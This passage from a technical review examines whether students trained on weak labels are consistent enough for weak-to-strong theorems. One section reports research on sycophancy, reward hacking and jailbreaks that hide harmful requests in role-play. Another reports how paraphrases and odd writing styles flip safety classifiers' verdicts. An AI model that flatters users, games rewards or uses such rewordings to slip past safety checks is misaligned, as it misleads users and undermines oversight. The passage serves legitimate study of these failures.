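Lang and colleagues write that their relaxed bounds allow adversarial examples at every input. The definition does allow them, because ρ can be zero even if the student's prediction changes on a small share of every input's neighbours. But the theorem is useful for such a student only if its bound is below the teacher's error at a tolerance large enough to cover the adversarial examples.

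In the fully connected class of 1,000 inputs, with every input labelled again, suppose the student repairs all 100 of the teacher's mistakes but is wrong on 10 inputs the teacher got right. Every input then has an adversarial example, since each correctly classified input has the 10 mistakes as neighbours and each mistake has the 990 correct ones. Under the strict definition, ρ is 100% and the theorem doesn't apply. At η = 1%, the student is consistent at the 990 inputs it gets right, so ρ is 1%. Robust expansion is 0.9 and the weak error is 11%, which gives a bound of 3.7%. The student's true error is 1%, and the bound is below the teacher's error of 10%. The theorem therefore guarantees correction for a student with an adversarial example at every input, as the paper claims.

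The guarantee disappears quickly as adversarial examples become more common. If the student is wrong on 20 good points, the tolerance has to be 2% and the bound rises to 7.2%. At 30 mistakes the bound is 10.5%, which is above the teacher's error, although the student's true error is only 3%. With pseudolabels on 6% of the inputs and a weak error of 10%, the theorem guarantees correction only if the tolerance is below about 0.3%. The relaxed theorem permits adversarial examples everywhere, but only if they are considerably rarer in each good point's neighbourhood than the teacher's mistakes are.

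## Ways to make a student consistent

Theorems can assume that the student treats neighbours alike, but engineers have to produce such a student. They can hide part of the input from the student, penalise inconsistency during training, build the student on pretrained features, or choose its training labels by how well they agree. These methods lead to different forms of consistency, and some do not make the student consistent at all.

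### Hiding part of the input

In Blum and Mitchell's co-training, the student is perfectly consistent before training starts. If the teacher's input is only the words on a web page and the student's input is only the words in the links that point to it, pages with the same link words are neighbours. The student gets the same input for each of these pages, so it gives them the same label whatever its weights are.

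Here c is 1 and q is 0 because the two descriptions are independent within each class. Suppose a class has 1,000 pages and the teacher mislabels 200 of them. The links to those 200 bad pages are a fair sample of the links in the class, so any set of good pages the student can pick out by links has neighbours among the same share of the bad pages. If the student is right on 90% of the good pages, it is also right on 90% of the bad ones.

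The bound then takes only a count. The student disagrees with the teacher on the 80 good points it gets wrong and the 180 bad points it gets right, so its weak error is 26%. For two classes and a true error of p,

weak error = (1 − α)p + α(1 − p) = α + (1 − 2α)p,

and solving for p gives Blum and Mitchell's formula:

true error = (weak error − α) / (1 − 2α).

In the example this is 6%/0.6, or 10%. With three or more classes, the formula gives an upper bound. The bound also holds for pages the teacher leaves unlabelled, because their links are a fair sample of the class too.

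Hiding the page makes the student consistent, but it doesn't make the data expand. Suppose the 200 mislabelled pages and their links are all in Spanish, so that no mislabelled page shares its link words with a correctly labelled one. Then c is 0, and the student can reproduce all of the teacher's mistakes by learning to mislabel Spanish links while remaining perfectly consistent. The links must also contain enough information to distinguish the classes. If pages of both classes have links that read only "click here", the student has to give all those pages the same label and will be wrong on some.

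Few data sets come with two such descriptions. Wei and colleagues point out that an input and a random neighbour could serve as the two descriptions, but they are highly correlated, which violates the independence assumption. Their network also takes the whole input, so it has to learn to be consistent.

### Penalising changed predictions

The theoretical penalty R(G) counts the inputs whose label changes under some alteration. Gradient descent can't lower this count directly, because a tiny change in the network's weights usually changes no labels, so practical methods penalise changes in the predicted probabilities instead. Three methods from 2018 to 2020 are now mainly of historical interest, but later work builds on them.

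Virtual adversarial training, or VAT, by Miyato and colleagues (2018), minimises

cross-entropy on the labels + λ × KL(p(x), p(x + r)).

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is high when the network gives the label a low probability. The network's predicted probabilities for x are p(x), and the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The weight λ controls the strength of the penalty, and r is the alteration, up to a fixed length, that changes the prediction the most.

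Each training step approximates r. The algorithm computes p(x), then adds a tiny random change to x, because the divergence is flat at x itself, and finds the direction in which the divergence grows fastest. It scales that direction to the allowed length to get r, computes the penalty, which needs no labels, and updates the weights to lower the whole loss.

Unsupervised Data Augmentation, or UDA, by Xie and colleagues (2020), replaces the search with a random, realistic alteration x̂:

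cross-entropy on the labels + λ × KL(p(x), p(x̂)).

A common way to alter text is back-translation, which means translating a sentence into another language and back. In each step, the algorithm alters every unlabelled input once, holds the prediction for the original fixed, and moves the prediction for the altered version towards it.

FixMatch, by Sohn and colleagues (2020), makes a mildly and a strongly altered version of each unlabelled image. If the network gives its top label for the mild version a probability of at least 0.95, the algorithm uses that label as the target for the strong version:

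cross-entropy on the labelled images + λ × cross-entropy between the confident labels and the predictions for the strong versions.

Images below the threshold add nothing to the loss in that step.

| Penalty | Which neighbour | What adds to the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| R(G) | The worst one in B(x) | Any change of label, counted as 1 |
| VAT | Approximately the worst within a fixed distance | A change in the probabilities |
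| UDA | A random realistic alteration | A change in the probabilities |
| FixMatch | A random strong alteration | A low probability for the confident label |

Measuring consistency by labels can give a very different result from measuring it by probabilities. Suppose there are two classes and an alteration lowers the probability of the top label from 51% to 49%. The label changes, so R(G) counts the input in full, but the divergence is only about 0.0008. If the probability instead falls from 99% to 60%, the label stays the same and R(G) doesn't change, but the divergence is about 0.46.

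Random alterations also miss rare failures. If one alteration in 100 changes the network's label for an image, R(G) counts the image in full, while UDA encounters the failure in about one of every 100 steps that train on that image. UDA and FixMatch therefore come closer to limiting the average inconsistency γ than the inconsistent mass ρ. FixMatch also skips the images the network is unsure about, whose labels are probably the easiest to change.

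### What the penalties add

Wei and colleagues added the parts of their objective one at a time on six image tasks. In each task, the teacher trained on labelled images of one kind, then provided the student with labels for images of another kind. The table gives each model's percentage accuracy on the second kind.

| Task | Teacher | Pseudolabels only | + VAT | + hidden-layer alterations | + ignoring some pseudolabels | Penalties without pseudolabels |
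|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits to house numbers | 35.8 | 38.3 | 41.7 | 42.5 | 46.8 | 20.6 |
| Handwritten digits to digits on coloured backgrounds | 57.3 | 60.7 | 79.8 | 81.4 | 93.8 | 28.9 |
| House numbers to handwritten digits | 85.4 | 92.3 | 97.6 | 97.9 | 98.9 | 83.2 |
| Synthetic digits to house numbers | 86.3 | 90.6 | 93.4 | 93.8 | 94.8 | 83.6 |
| Synthetic to real traffic signs | 77.8 | 85.7 | 90.5 | 93.0 | 95.4 | 42.8 |
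| Photographs, STL-10 to CIFAR-10 | 58.7 | 62.0 | 62.3 | 63.9 | 67.0 | 67.6 |

Without a consistency penalty, the student outperformed its teacher on all six tasks, by 2.5 to 7.9 points. VAT added another 6 points on average, ranging from 0.3 on the photographs to 19.1 on the digits with coloured backgrounds. Altering the network's hidden layers as well as the image added about 1 point. This step is meant to make consistency on the training images carry over to new ones.

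The next step added about 4 points by addressing a weakness of VAT. When the student rejects a pseudolabel, the cross-entropy term keeps pulling it towards that label, so the student stays unsure and a small change to the input can easily change its answer. The affected inputs include the bad points it has repaired. Wei and colleagues therefore let the student ignore the pseudolabels it fitted worst and trained it to be confident on those inputs instead.

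The main objection to consistency penalties is that they can make a student consistently wrong. The last column shows results for a student trained on the true labels of the original images and on the penalties for the new ones, but not on pseudolabels. It did worse than the teacher on five of the six tasks. A student can satisfy the penalties by settling confidently on the wrong labels, and it needs the pseudolabels to correct these errors.

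These results are from single training runs, except for the step that ignores pseudolabels, which Wei and colleagues averaged over three runs. They used true labels for the new images, which a real user would not have, to tune the settings and decide when to stop training. They reported accuracy but not R(G), so the table shows that the penalties helped but not how consistent the students became.

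*Characterizing the Impacts of Semi-supervised Learning for Programmatic Weak Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found a smaller role for such methods on eight benchmarks labelled by sets of hand-written rules or similar sources. To use unlabelled inputs, the study tried VAT, UDA with English–German back-translation, and methods without a consistency penalty, such as training the student on its own predictions.

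These techniques were unnecessary on six of the eight benchmarks, where discarding doubtful labels and letting the student revise the rest achieved 90% of the gains possible with them. The rules left less than 31% of the inputs unlabelled on these six, and ignoring those inputs lowered accuracy by less than 2.5 points even when the rest had correct labels. When the rules left more than 65% unlabelled, the techniques raised accuracy by as much as 16 points. The two-word teacher is well within this range, since it leaves 94% of the film reviews unlabelled.

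Lang and colleagues cite the study by Li and colleagues as evidence that adversarial training does little for pseudolabel correction or for accuracy on unlabelled inputs. The study is weaker evidence about correction, because Li and colleagues applied the penalties to inputs that had no labels or whose labels they had discarded, whereas Wei and colleagues apply theirs to pseudolabelled inputs.

A penalty also does harm when an alteration changes the correct answer, as when back-translation drops a "not" from a film review. If back-translation changes the correct label of 4% of the reviews, a student that gives every review and its translation the same label must be wrong on one text in each of those pairs. Its error over all the reviews and translations together is at least 2%, however good its pseudolabels are. Increasing λ only makes it harder for the student to give the two texts in such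 a pair different labels.

### Starting from pretrained features

Li and colleagues found that the techniques for unlabelled inputs helped more when the student was smaller, possibly because a large pretrained network already treats similar inputs alike. The linear student in the film-review experiment depends on this property because its training changes only the classifier's weights, not the SentenceBERT embeddings.

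Two inputs with similar embeddings are certain to get the same label if the student's margin is large enough. The gap at x is the score of the student's chosen label minus the highest score of any other label. Suppose the difference between any two labels' scores changes by at most L when the embedding moves by one unit. L is called a Lipschitz constant. The student then gives x and x′ the same label whenever

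distance between their embeddings < gap at x / L.

For a linear classifier with two classes, gap/L is the distance from the embedding to the decision boundary. Suppose all embeddings have length 1 and the embedding of a review is 0.4 from the boundary. A paraphrase with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the review is 0.32 from the review, so it must get the same label. At a similarity of 0.90 the distance is 0.45, so the guarantee no longer applies.

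This calculation also shows why the bag-of-words student can copy the teacher. The student represents a review by its word counts, so replacing one "incredible" with "horrible" changes two counts by 1 each and moves the review by √2. The copying student relies on these two words alone, with equal and opposite weights, so a review with one "incredible" is only about 0.71 from the boundary, and its paraphrase lies on the other side. Lang and colleagues mention that penalizing large weights during training might prevent the copying. The penalty favours spreading the weight over other words in the same reviews, and those words stay the same when one word changes.

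The condition is stricter than necessary, because only movement towards the boundary can change the label. In the film-review experiment, where embeddings have 768 dimensions, a move of length 0.4 in a random direction changes an embedding's distance from the boundary by only about 0.014. Paraphrasing doesn't move embeddings at random, but a linear student could still agree with most of an input's neighbours even when the worst-case guarantee covers few of them. Pretrained features are therefore more likely to provide the average form of consistency than the strict one.

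When training also changes the features, inputs that start close together can move apart. Wei and colleagues give a lower bound on the margin of a whole network with smooth activation functions. The bound is large when the gap between the output scores is large and small disturbances in any layer have little effect on later layers. For the student to be consistent at x with room to spare, this must hold for every altered version of x.

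Pretrained features can also place inputs with different labels close together. A positive and a negative review of the same film have much in common, so their embeddings may be similar. If so, a student with a large margin would have to give both the same label. Training only the classifier cannot separate two reviews that have the same embedding.

### Choosing labels that agree

An engineer can also filter the labels the student trains on. The cut statistic, one of the filters Li and colleagues tested, compares each pseudolabel with those of the input's nearest neighbours in an embedding space and removes the labels that differ most. This leaves fewer neighbouring inputs with opposite labels, so the student can fit its training labels with less inconsistency. On a benchmark of chemical–protein relations, the filter alone beat the best general method in the study, and combining the two reached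 a new best accuracy of 60.1%. But if most of a neighbourhood has the wrong label, the filter removes the correct ones.

DC-W2S, the method by Chan and colleagues for scoring steps of biological reasoning, also looks at neighbours. It works as follows:

1. A small language model writes 351,000 chains of reasoning about how switching off one gene affects another.
2. Six automatic labellers judge each step. Three are a larger model with different prompts, and three use smaller models to continue the reasoning and check whether at least half of the continuations reach the known answer. A majority vote gives the pseudolabel.
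3. Each step gets a self-consensus score, which is 1 minus the variance of the six judgments. It is 1 if all six agree and 0.75 if they split evenly.
4. Each step also gets a neighbourhood-consensus score, which is the average self-consensus of the 20 steps with the most similar embeddings. An optional filter limits these to steps about similar genes.
5. High or low values of the two scores sort the steps into four groups. The method then picks chains so that each group supplies about a quarter of the steps, and can leave the labels of some groups out of the training loss.

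The neighbourhood score measures whether the labellers agree with one another at nearby steps, not whether nearby steps have the same label. If all six labellers call a step correct and all six call each of its 20 neighbours incorrect, both scores are at their maximum. DC-W2S would then keep the step's label as one of its most reliable, but the cut statistic would not.

The theorem by Chan and colleagues still assumes that the student is consistent at most steps, and nothing in the procedure makes it consistent. Choosing better labels may reduce the teacher error α among the labels used, but the theorem doesn't model the selection.

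A language model wrote eight answers to each question, and the trained scorer chose one. The chosen answers were graded by F1 score, which combines the share of predicted effects that are real with the share of real effects that were found. On a type of cell absent from the scorer's training data, training on 100,000 selected chains gave about 64.5%, against 64.0% for all 351,000. When a different model wrote the answers, the full set gave 70.6%, against 68.4% and 69.7% for two selected sets. On a separate task about disease genetics, the selected sets reached about 89% and the full set 87.4%, which was no better than taking the model's single most likely answer without a scorer. Selection greatly reduces the training data needed with little loss in F1, but these results don't show whether the student became more consistent or corrected its teachers' judgments of individual steps.

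### Consistency training of language models

Researchers also apply consistency penalties to language models that change their answers for irrelevant reasons. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) studied two such failures in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. In sycophancy, the model agrees with a user's wrong opinion. In a jailbreak, the model answers a harmful request it would otherwise refuse, because the prompt hides the request inside, for example, a role-playing game.

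Each training example pairs a clean prompt with a wrapped one, which adds misleading text to the same request. Chua and colleagues introduced bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) in 2024. BCT has the model answer the clean prompt, then trains it to give the same answer to the wrapped one. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead compares activations, the internal values the model computes while reading a prompt. It penalises the squared distance between the activations for the two prompts, over the text they share at the end.

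Irpan and colleagues first tested a small model, Gemma 2 2B, by copying the activations from the clean prompt into the model as it read the wrapped one. This raised the rate at which it avoided sycophancy from 49% to 86%. ACT raised the rate from 49% to 64%, less than half that gain. For jailbreaks, they trained Gemini 2.5 Flash, and BCT cut the success rate of attacks on one set of harmful requests from 67.8% to 2.9%. Averaged over two sets of requests, the methods compare as follows.

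| Method | Successful attacks | Harmless but suspicious-looking requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

The values in the last column are imprecise because they come from fewer than 200 requests, but BCT clearly made the model refuse more harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of acceptable requests to the training data would fix this.

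In a separate experiment on sycophancy with Gemma 3 4B, BCT made the answers to the two prompts more alike but moved their activations further apart. A model can therefore give consistent answers without similar internal representations, so measuring distances between features can miss consistency.

Other papers vary what the model has to keep constant. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) applies the penalty to other internal values, including the attention weights, which control how much the model draws on each earlier word. Both of its new methods performed competitively on every type of failure tested. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), the teacher reads a harmful request directly while the student reads a jailbreak version of it. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (Li, Wang and colleagues,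 2026) splits long answers into segments and penalises the segments whose meaning changes most, because two answers can be similar overall and still differ in a crucial name or conclusion.

Most of these methods train on alterations that an engineer has collected, so they limit the average inconsistency over those alterations, not the worst case. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) describes an exception by Fu and Barez, which searches the model's internal representations for the most disruptive paraphrase, much as VAT searches around an image, and improved worst-case results by about 0.5 to 4%.

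BCT and ACT have no separate teacher. The model's own answer to the clean prompt is the pseudolabel for the wrapped prompt. If training worked perfectly, the model would be right on wrapped prompts as often as on clean ones. A model that is right on 95% of clean prompts and 50% of wrapped ones would improve to 95% on wrapped prompts, but one that is right on only 30% of clean prompts would fall from 50% to 30%. Irpan and colleagues warn that the method can make a model consistently unsafe, so they trained only on prompts where the model answered the clean version safely.

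In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned language models to have specific faults and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The table gives the average percentage-point change in how often each fault appeared after ACT and BCT, over 20 runs each.

| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting loopholes in a task (reward hacking) | −55.2 | −48.5 |
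| Broad misbehaviour after narrow harmful training | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

The sycophantic models often gave sycophantic answers to the clean prompts too, so training spread the sycophancy. ACT made it worse in 18 of its 20 runs. BCT did so in about two thirds of its runs, which could be chance. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes faults that vary from one answer to the next and strengthens those that appear reliably. They found that reward-hacking answers varied far more in wording than sycophantic ones.

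The other five methods train the model on its own answers after selecting, scoring or revising them. Some of their benefit doesn't come from consistency. Retraining a model on its own most likely answers reduced reward hacking by about 7 points and left sycophancy almost unchanged. Two of the five methods raised sycophancy, by 4 and 8 points. Averaged over these methods, sycophancy rose by about 20 points in Llama models without instruction training but hardly changed in the versions already trained with human feedback.

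The choice of what counts as irrelevant can also be wrong. One clean prompt in Africa and Mani's study asks whether to leave a small emergency fund in a savings account. The wrapped version adds that the user is willing to take significant risks for higher returns. A financial adviser might reasonably answer the two differently, but consistency training teaches the model to ignore the added sentence.

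## Whether fine-tuned networks are consistent enough

An engineer can measure a student's consistency by sampling inputs and their neighbours. For the film reviews, the steps would be:

1. Draw reviews at random from those the teacher labelled.
2. Generate several paraphrases of each review and discard any that change its class.
3. Run the student on everything and note, for each review, the share of its paraphrases that get a different label from the review itself.
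4. Average these shares to estimate the average inconsistency γ. Count the reviews whose share is above the tolerance η to estimate the inconsistent mass ρ.

A flip, from here on, is a change of label between an input and one of its neighbours.

### How many draws it takes

Estimating γ takes many reviews. Suppose the engineer draws one paraphrase for each of 1,000 reviews and the student flips on 20 of them. The estimate is 2%, with a 95% interval from about 1.1% to 2.9%. This interval contains both break-even values of γ for the negative film reviews, which were 1.3% and 2.6%, depending on the tolerance. With 10,000 reviews, the margin shrinks to about 0.3 percentage points either way.

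Estimating ρ takes many paraphrases of each review. If the student flips on a share p of a review's paraphrases, the chance of seeing no flip in n random draws is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p is more than about 3/n. So if 30 random paraphrases produce no flip, the engineer can be 95% confident that the student flips on fewer than 10% of all the review's paraphrases. Checking a tolerance of 1% takes 300 paraphrases per review.

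Published studies often use four or five paraphrases per input, which is too few to tell whether the flip rate on a single input is above or below a tolerance. If a student flips on 20% of a review's paraphrases, a test of five random paraphrases will show no flips about a third of the time. If it flips on only 3%, 14% of such tests will still show at least one flip, giving an estimated flip rate of at least 20%.

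A single label flip refutes exact consistency (η = 0) at an input, but sampling can't confirm it, because the paraphrase that changes the label may be one that nobody drew. A deliberate search can target such paraphrases. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a generator trained to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but make a model answer it wrongly. The models got many questions wrong under at least one of five such paraphrases after answering the originals correctly. Larger models failed less often on a single paraphrase but still had worst-case failures. Confirming exact consistency would take a proof, such as the one available for a linear student whose distance to the decision boundary is known.

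Studies also count flips in two ways, by question or by pair, and the results can differ several-fold for the same model. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a question with four paraphrases, one of which flips the answer. The flip rate is 100% by question and 25% by pair. The pair-level rate estimates γ. The question-level rate is a rough stand-in for ρ and depends on how many paraphrases are used. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) added paraphrases one at a time and found that the share of questions with a single consistent answer fell with every addition, regardless of order.

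### Flips that are not the student's fault

A perfect student changes its prediction when a paraphrase changes the true label. If the generator changed the true label 4% of the time, a perfect student would have a γ of 4%, which is above both break-even values for the film reviews.

This has happened in published work. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured how often language models that grade other models' output change their verdict when the instruction is reworded. They withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark, partly because one of its instructions reversed the meaning of the answers. A judge that understood every instruction perfectly would have seemed inconsistent, and the mistake inflated the measured disagreement for every judge.

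Filtering paraphrases reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, checked their paraphrases with a language model and with a second model that tests whether each text implies the other. Human annotators then judged about 1,250 pairs and agreed that 92–98% of them asked the same question. The remaining 2–8% is as large as the γ that the theorems allow, although a paraphrase can change a question slightly without changing its answer. The effect was small in one medical case. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) reports that only ten of a fine-tuned model's 114 flips came from rewrites that changed what the question asked.

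Filtering can also remove real flips. Lang and colleagues kept a paraphrase only if a classifier trained on true labels gave it the right class. That classifier appears to have been linear and to have used the same SentenceBERT embeddings as the student. Two such classifiers will tend to change their labels on the same paraphrases, so the filter would discard many of the student's flips along with the bad paraphrases. This does little harm to an estimate of expansion, which was their purpose, but reusing the filter to measure γ would probably give a value that is too low.

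A model may also give different answers to the same input. The theorems treat the student as a fixed function, but a language model behind a commercial service often isn't one. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, compared the same pairs of answers ten times each under identical conditions. The verdict flipped on about 6–8% of runs for Gemini and 3% for Claude. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore run each wording twice and subtract the judge's disagreement with itself. The subtraction can make an erratic judge look insensitive to wording, because such a judge has little agreement left to lose, so they disregard any result where the judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time.

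### Small perturbations, augmentations and formatting

The robust accuracies discussed earlier show that networks are not consistent enough under adversarial changes to pixels. Even specialised robust training left them inconsistent on a large share of images, and ordinary training does much worse.

Crops, flips and colour changes are closer to the neighbourhoods Wei and colleagues had in mind, but a search found no published flip rates under these augmentations. Methods such as FixMatch train directly on augmented pairs, so their students are probably fairly consistent under the same augmentations. This guess applies to augmentations drawn from the training distribution and is weak evidence about the worst augmentation of each image.

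For text, the closest equivalent of a small perturbation is an accidental edit. *perturber* (2026) reports tests on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, that edited the questions but not the answer options. A doubled space or a typo turned some correct answers into wrong ones. Swapping a word for one that people commonly confuse with it changed around fifty of each model's answers but hardly changed its accuracy, because some wrong answers also became correct. If the tests used the standard set of 1,172 questions, fifty changes is about 4% of the answers.

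### Paraphrases

Researchers knew before 2025 that language models are sensitive to wording. The more recent studies measure how often individual answers change, the quantity the theorems need.

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. They turned sampling off so that any change had to come from the wording. They graded each answer as correct or incorrect, with a third grade for factual questions the model declined to answer, and counted the questions whose paraphrases received different grades.

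| Model | SimpleQA (facts) | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 (harder mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 29.7% | 21.0% | 15.1% | 7.7% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 35.5% | 25.8% | 16.5% | 12.3% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 8.2% | 41.1% | 47.6% | 27.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.2% | 29.9% | 28.5% | 31.8% |

The lowest figures are misleading. On a subset of SimpleQA, Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer 95% of the questions, so it was consistent in the same way as a student that calls every review positive. Average accuracy did not show most of the instability. For one small model on TruthfulQA, a majority vote over the paraphrases was exactly as accurate as the original wording, but the two differed on 23% of the questions.

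Larger models were more consistent, as were models that reasoned at length before answering. All 13 models were weaker than the strongest ones available when the study appeared, so current models may be more consistent. The grades also understate disagreement, because they treat two different wrong answers as the same.

Lunardi and colleagues ran 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, giving each question in its original wording and five paraphrases. On average, 15–30% of the questions received more than one answer. If six versions of a question do not all get the same answer, at least five of their 15 pairs conflict, so γ is at least a third of the question-level rate, or 5–10%. Six of the models scored about 24% on every benchmark, apparently because they always chose the same option. Those six are almost perfectly consistent, so the other 28 must on average be less consistent than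 these figures suggest.

None of these quite matches the theorems' setting, in which the student is a classifier fine-tuned for one task. Safety classifiers come closer. They score how likely a chatbot's response is to be safe, with a score below 0.5 meaning "unsafe". In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) paraphrased responses and reported how many had at least one paraphrase with the opposite label, as separate rates for responses with low, middling and high scores.

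| Classifier | Score up to 0.25 (unsafe) | Score between (ambiguous) | Score from 0.75 (safe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

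Most flips occurred on the minority of responses that a classifier scored as ambiguous or unsafe. Among responses it confidently scored as safe, fewer than 1% had a flip. Some of the ambiguous and unsafe groups were probably tiny (a flip rate of 83.3%, for example, is what 5 out of 6 gives). The overall rate depends on the share of responses in each group. If 90% were confidently safe and 5% fell in each of the other groups, the rate for the larger Llama Guard would be about 7%.

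The rates also depend heavily on what counts as a neighbour. When Pinneri and Louizos rewrote the responses as legalese, pirate talk, Shakespearean English and overwrought drama, the flip rate on confidently safe responses rose from 0.25% to 6.5% for the larger Llama Guard and from 0.06% to 18.9% for the larger Granite Guardian. They also trained the classifiers to give all paraphrases of a response the same score. This greatly reduced flips on ordinary paraphrases, but on the unusual styles it raised the two models' flip rates on confidently safe responses to 10.0% and 26.9%.

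Fine-tuning can make models that answer questions about X-rays more consistent. In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, 74% of a model's predictions on one data set flipped when the question was reworded, although the model was right 78.7% of the time. Training a small set of added weights cut the flip rate to 13%. *PSF-Med* (2026) reports pair-level flip rates for several such models, from 36.8% for a general radiology model down to 3.3% for a fine-tuned one. On data from a different hospital, the model with the 3.3% rate flipped 10.3% of the time and was right on only 40% of questions. Another version flipped slightly more often on the familiar data but kept its accuracy at 82%. Flips were most common, at 25–35%, when the rewording changed a question about the presence of a finding into one about its absence, or the reverse.

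Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges on 880 items. Beyond each judge's own noise, rewording the instruction lowered agreement by about 18 points when the judge rated a summary's coherence from one to five, 6 points when it checked a fact, and 3 to 5 points when it chose between two texts. The paraphrases left the items unchanged. A student trained on pseudolabels normally sees the same instruction every time, so these figures are weak evidence about its consistency across neighbouring inputs.

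### Students trained on weak labels

None of the networks above learned from a weaker model's labels in the way the theorems describe. A non-exhaustive search found no paper that measures γ or ρ in such a student.

Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) made the closest measurement in *Generalizing Trust*. They trained a 410-million-parameter language model on the labels of a 14-million-parameter one, then tested both on adversarially altered text and on film-review sentences rewritten in other styles, such as with Shakespearean vocabulary. Even without robustness training, the student was more accurate than its teacher on both kinds of text. When they trained only the teacher to resist adversarial changes, its accuracy on adversarial text rose from 71% to 78%, and the student no longer surpassed it. The student surpassed the teacher again once it also had robustness training.

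These are accuracies, which only loosely constrain consistency. With two classes, a student changes its prediction between a text and its altered version exactly when it is right on one and wrong on the other. A student that is right on 80% of the originals and 75% of the altered versions could therefore change its prediction on anywhere from 5% to 45% of the pairs.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how consistent the film-review student might have been. It was right on 95.5% of the negative reviews the teacher had labelled, but on only 85.8% of those the teacher hadn't. A paraphrase of a labelled review becomes unlabelled if it drops the word the teacher relied on. If such paraphrases were typical unlabelled reviews, the student would flip between review and paraphrase in at least 9.7% of these pairs, nearly four times the higher break-even value. The real rate is probably lower,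 because a review that called a film horrible is likely to stay clearly negative without that word. Lang and colleagues had both the student and the paraphrasing model, so they could have measured the rate directly with little extra work.

A 2021 result on images suggests that imperfect teachers can also damage consistency. In *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, students trained against adversarial examples lost much of their robustness when their labels came from a teacher that was not robust. Some students became more robust than their teachers, mostly when the teacher was small or moderate in size.

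Lang and colleagues omitted the inconsistency term from their own test, and later papers that build on their theorem have not measured it either. Chan and colleagues assume that the scorer in DC-W2S is consistent. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* also states its theorem for a student that is consistent within a tolerance. The experiments described in its introduction test whether a larger share of "overlap" points in the training data is associated with better students, which is relevant to expansion rather than consistency.

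Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, cite the theorem as motivation, but the consistency they measure is the teacher's. They sample ten answers from the weak model to each mathematics question and keep the question for training if enough of the answers match. This improves the labels but does not measure whether the student treats neighbouring questions alike. Their baseline results show that copying the teacher is a practical problem. On school mathematics, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on the unfiltered labels of an 8-billion-parameter one recovered only 7% of the gap to training on correct labels. Either the student was inconsistent or the data expanded too little, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

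### Measured rates against the theorems' limits

Paraphrases are the only neighbourhood with both break-even values and measured rates. The limits below are for the negative film reviews at a tolerance of 10%. With five paraphrases, a single flip makes an input's observed share of flipped paraphrases 20%, so question-level rates are a crude estimate of ρ at this tolerance.

| Study | Quantity | Measured | Limit |
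|---|---|---|---|
| *PSF-Med*, two fine-tuned models | γ | 3.3–10.3% | 2.6% |
| Lunardi and colleagues | γ, at least | 5–10% | 2.6% |
| Lunardi and colleagues | Questions with more than one answer | 15–30% | 26% |
| Faghih and colleagues | Questions with conflicting grades | 4–48% | 26% |
| Pinneri and Louizos, for the mix assumed above | Responses with a flip | about 7% | 26% |

Every measured γ is above its limit, while several of the question-level rates are below theirs. The two comparisons disagree because Markov's inequality overstates ρ when flips are concentrated on a few inputs. If the student had the lowest rates that Lunardi and colleagues' results allow, 15% of inputs would be inconsistent and γ would be 5%. This γ is nearly twice its limit, but the bound computed directly from the 15% is about 8%, below the teacher's 11%.

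The limits are also optimistic, because they assume plain expansion. With pseudolabels on only 6% of the inputs, the tolerance may have to be below 0.6%. Checking that a single input meets that tolerance takes around 500 paraphrases with no flips, a hundred times as many as most of these studies drew.

Fine-tuned networks are further from meeting the strict theorems' requirements. Cai and colleagues' bound guarantees an improvement on a teacher with 10% error only if the student is exactly consistent on more than 99.3% of inputs, but five ordinary paraphrases were enough to reveal inconsistency on 15–30% of questions.

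### What explains the improvement

Lang and colleagues relaxed the consistency condition because students beat their teachers without adversarial training. The measurements give this limited support. Fine-tuned networks are not exactly consistent under paraphrase, but students of that kind still correct their teachers, so correction can't require exact consistency.

Average consistency may not be the cause. A theorem of this kind gives a sufficient condition, so a student may improve for other reasons, such as having too few examples to learn its teacher's mistakes. Larger models flip their predictions less often, and Burns and colleagues found that larger students repeat fewer of their teachers' errors, which suggests a link. But larger models also know more before fine-tuning, which would produce both effects even without a causal link between them.

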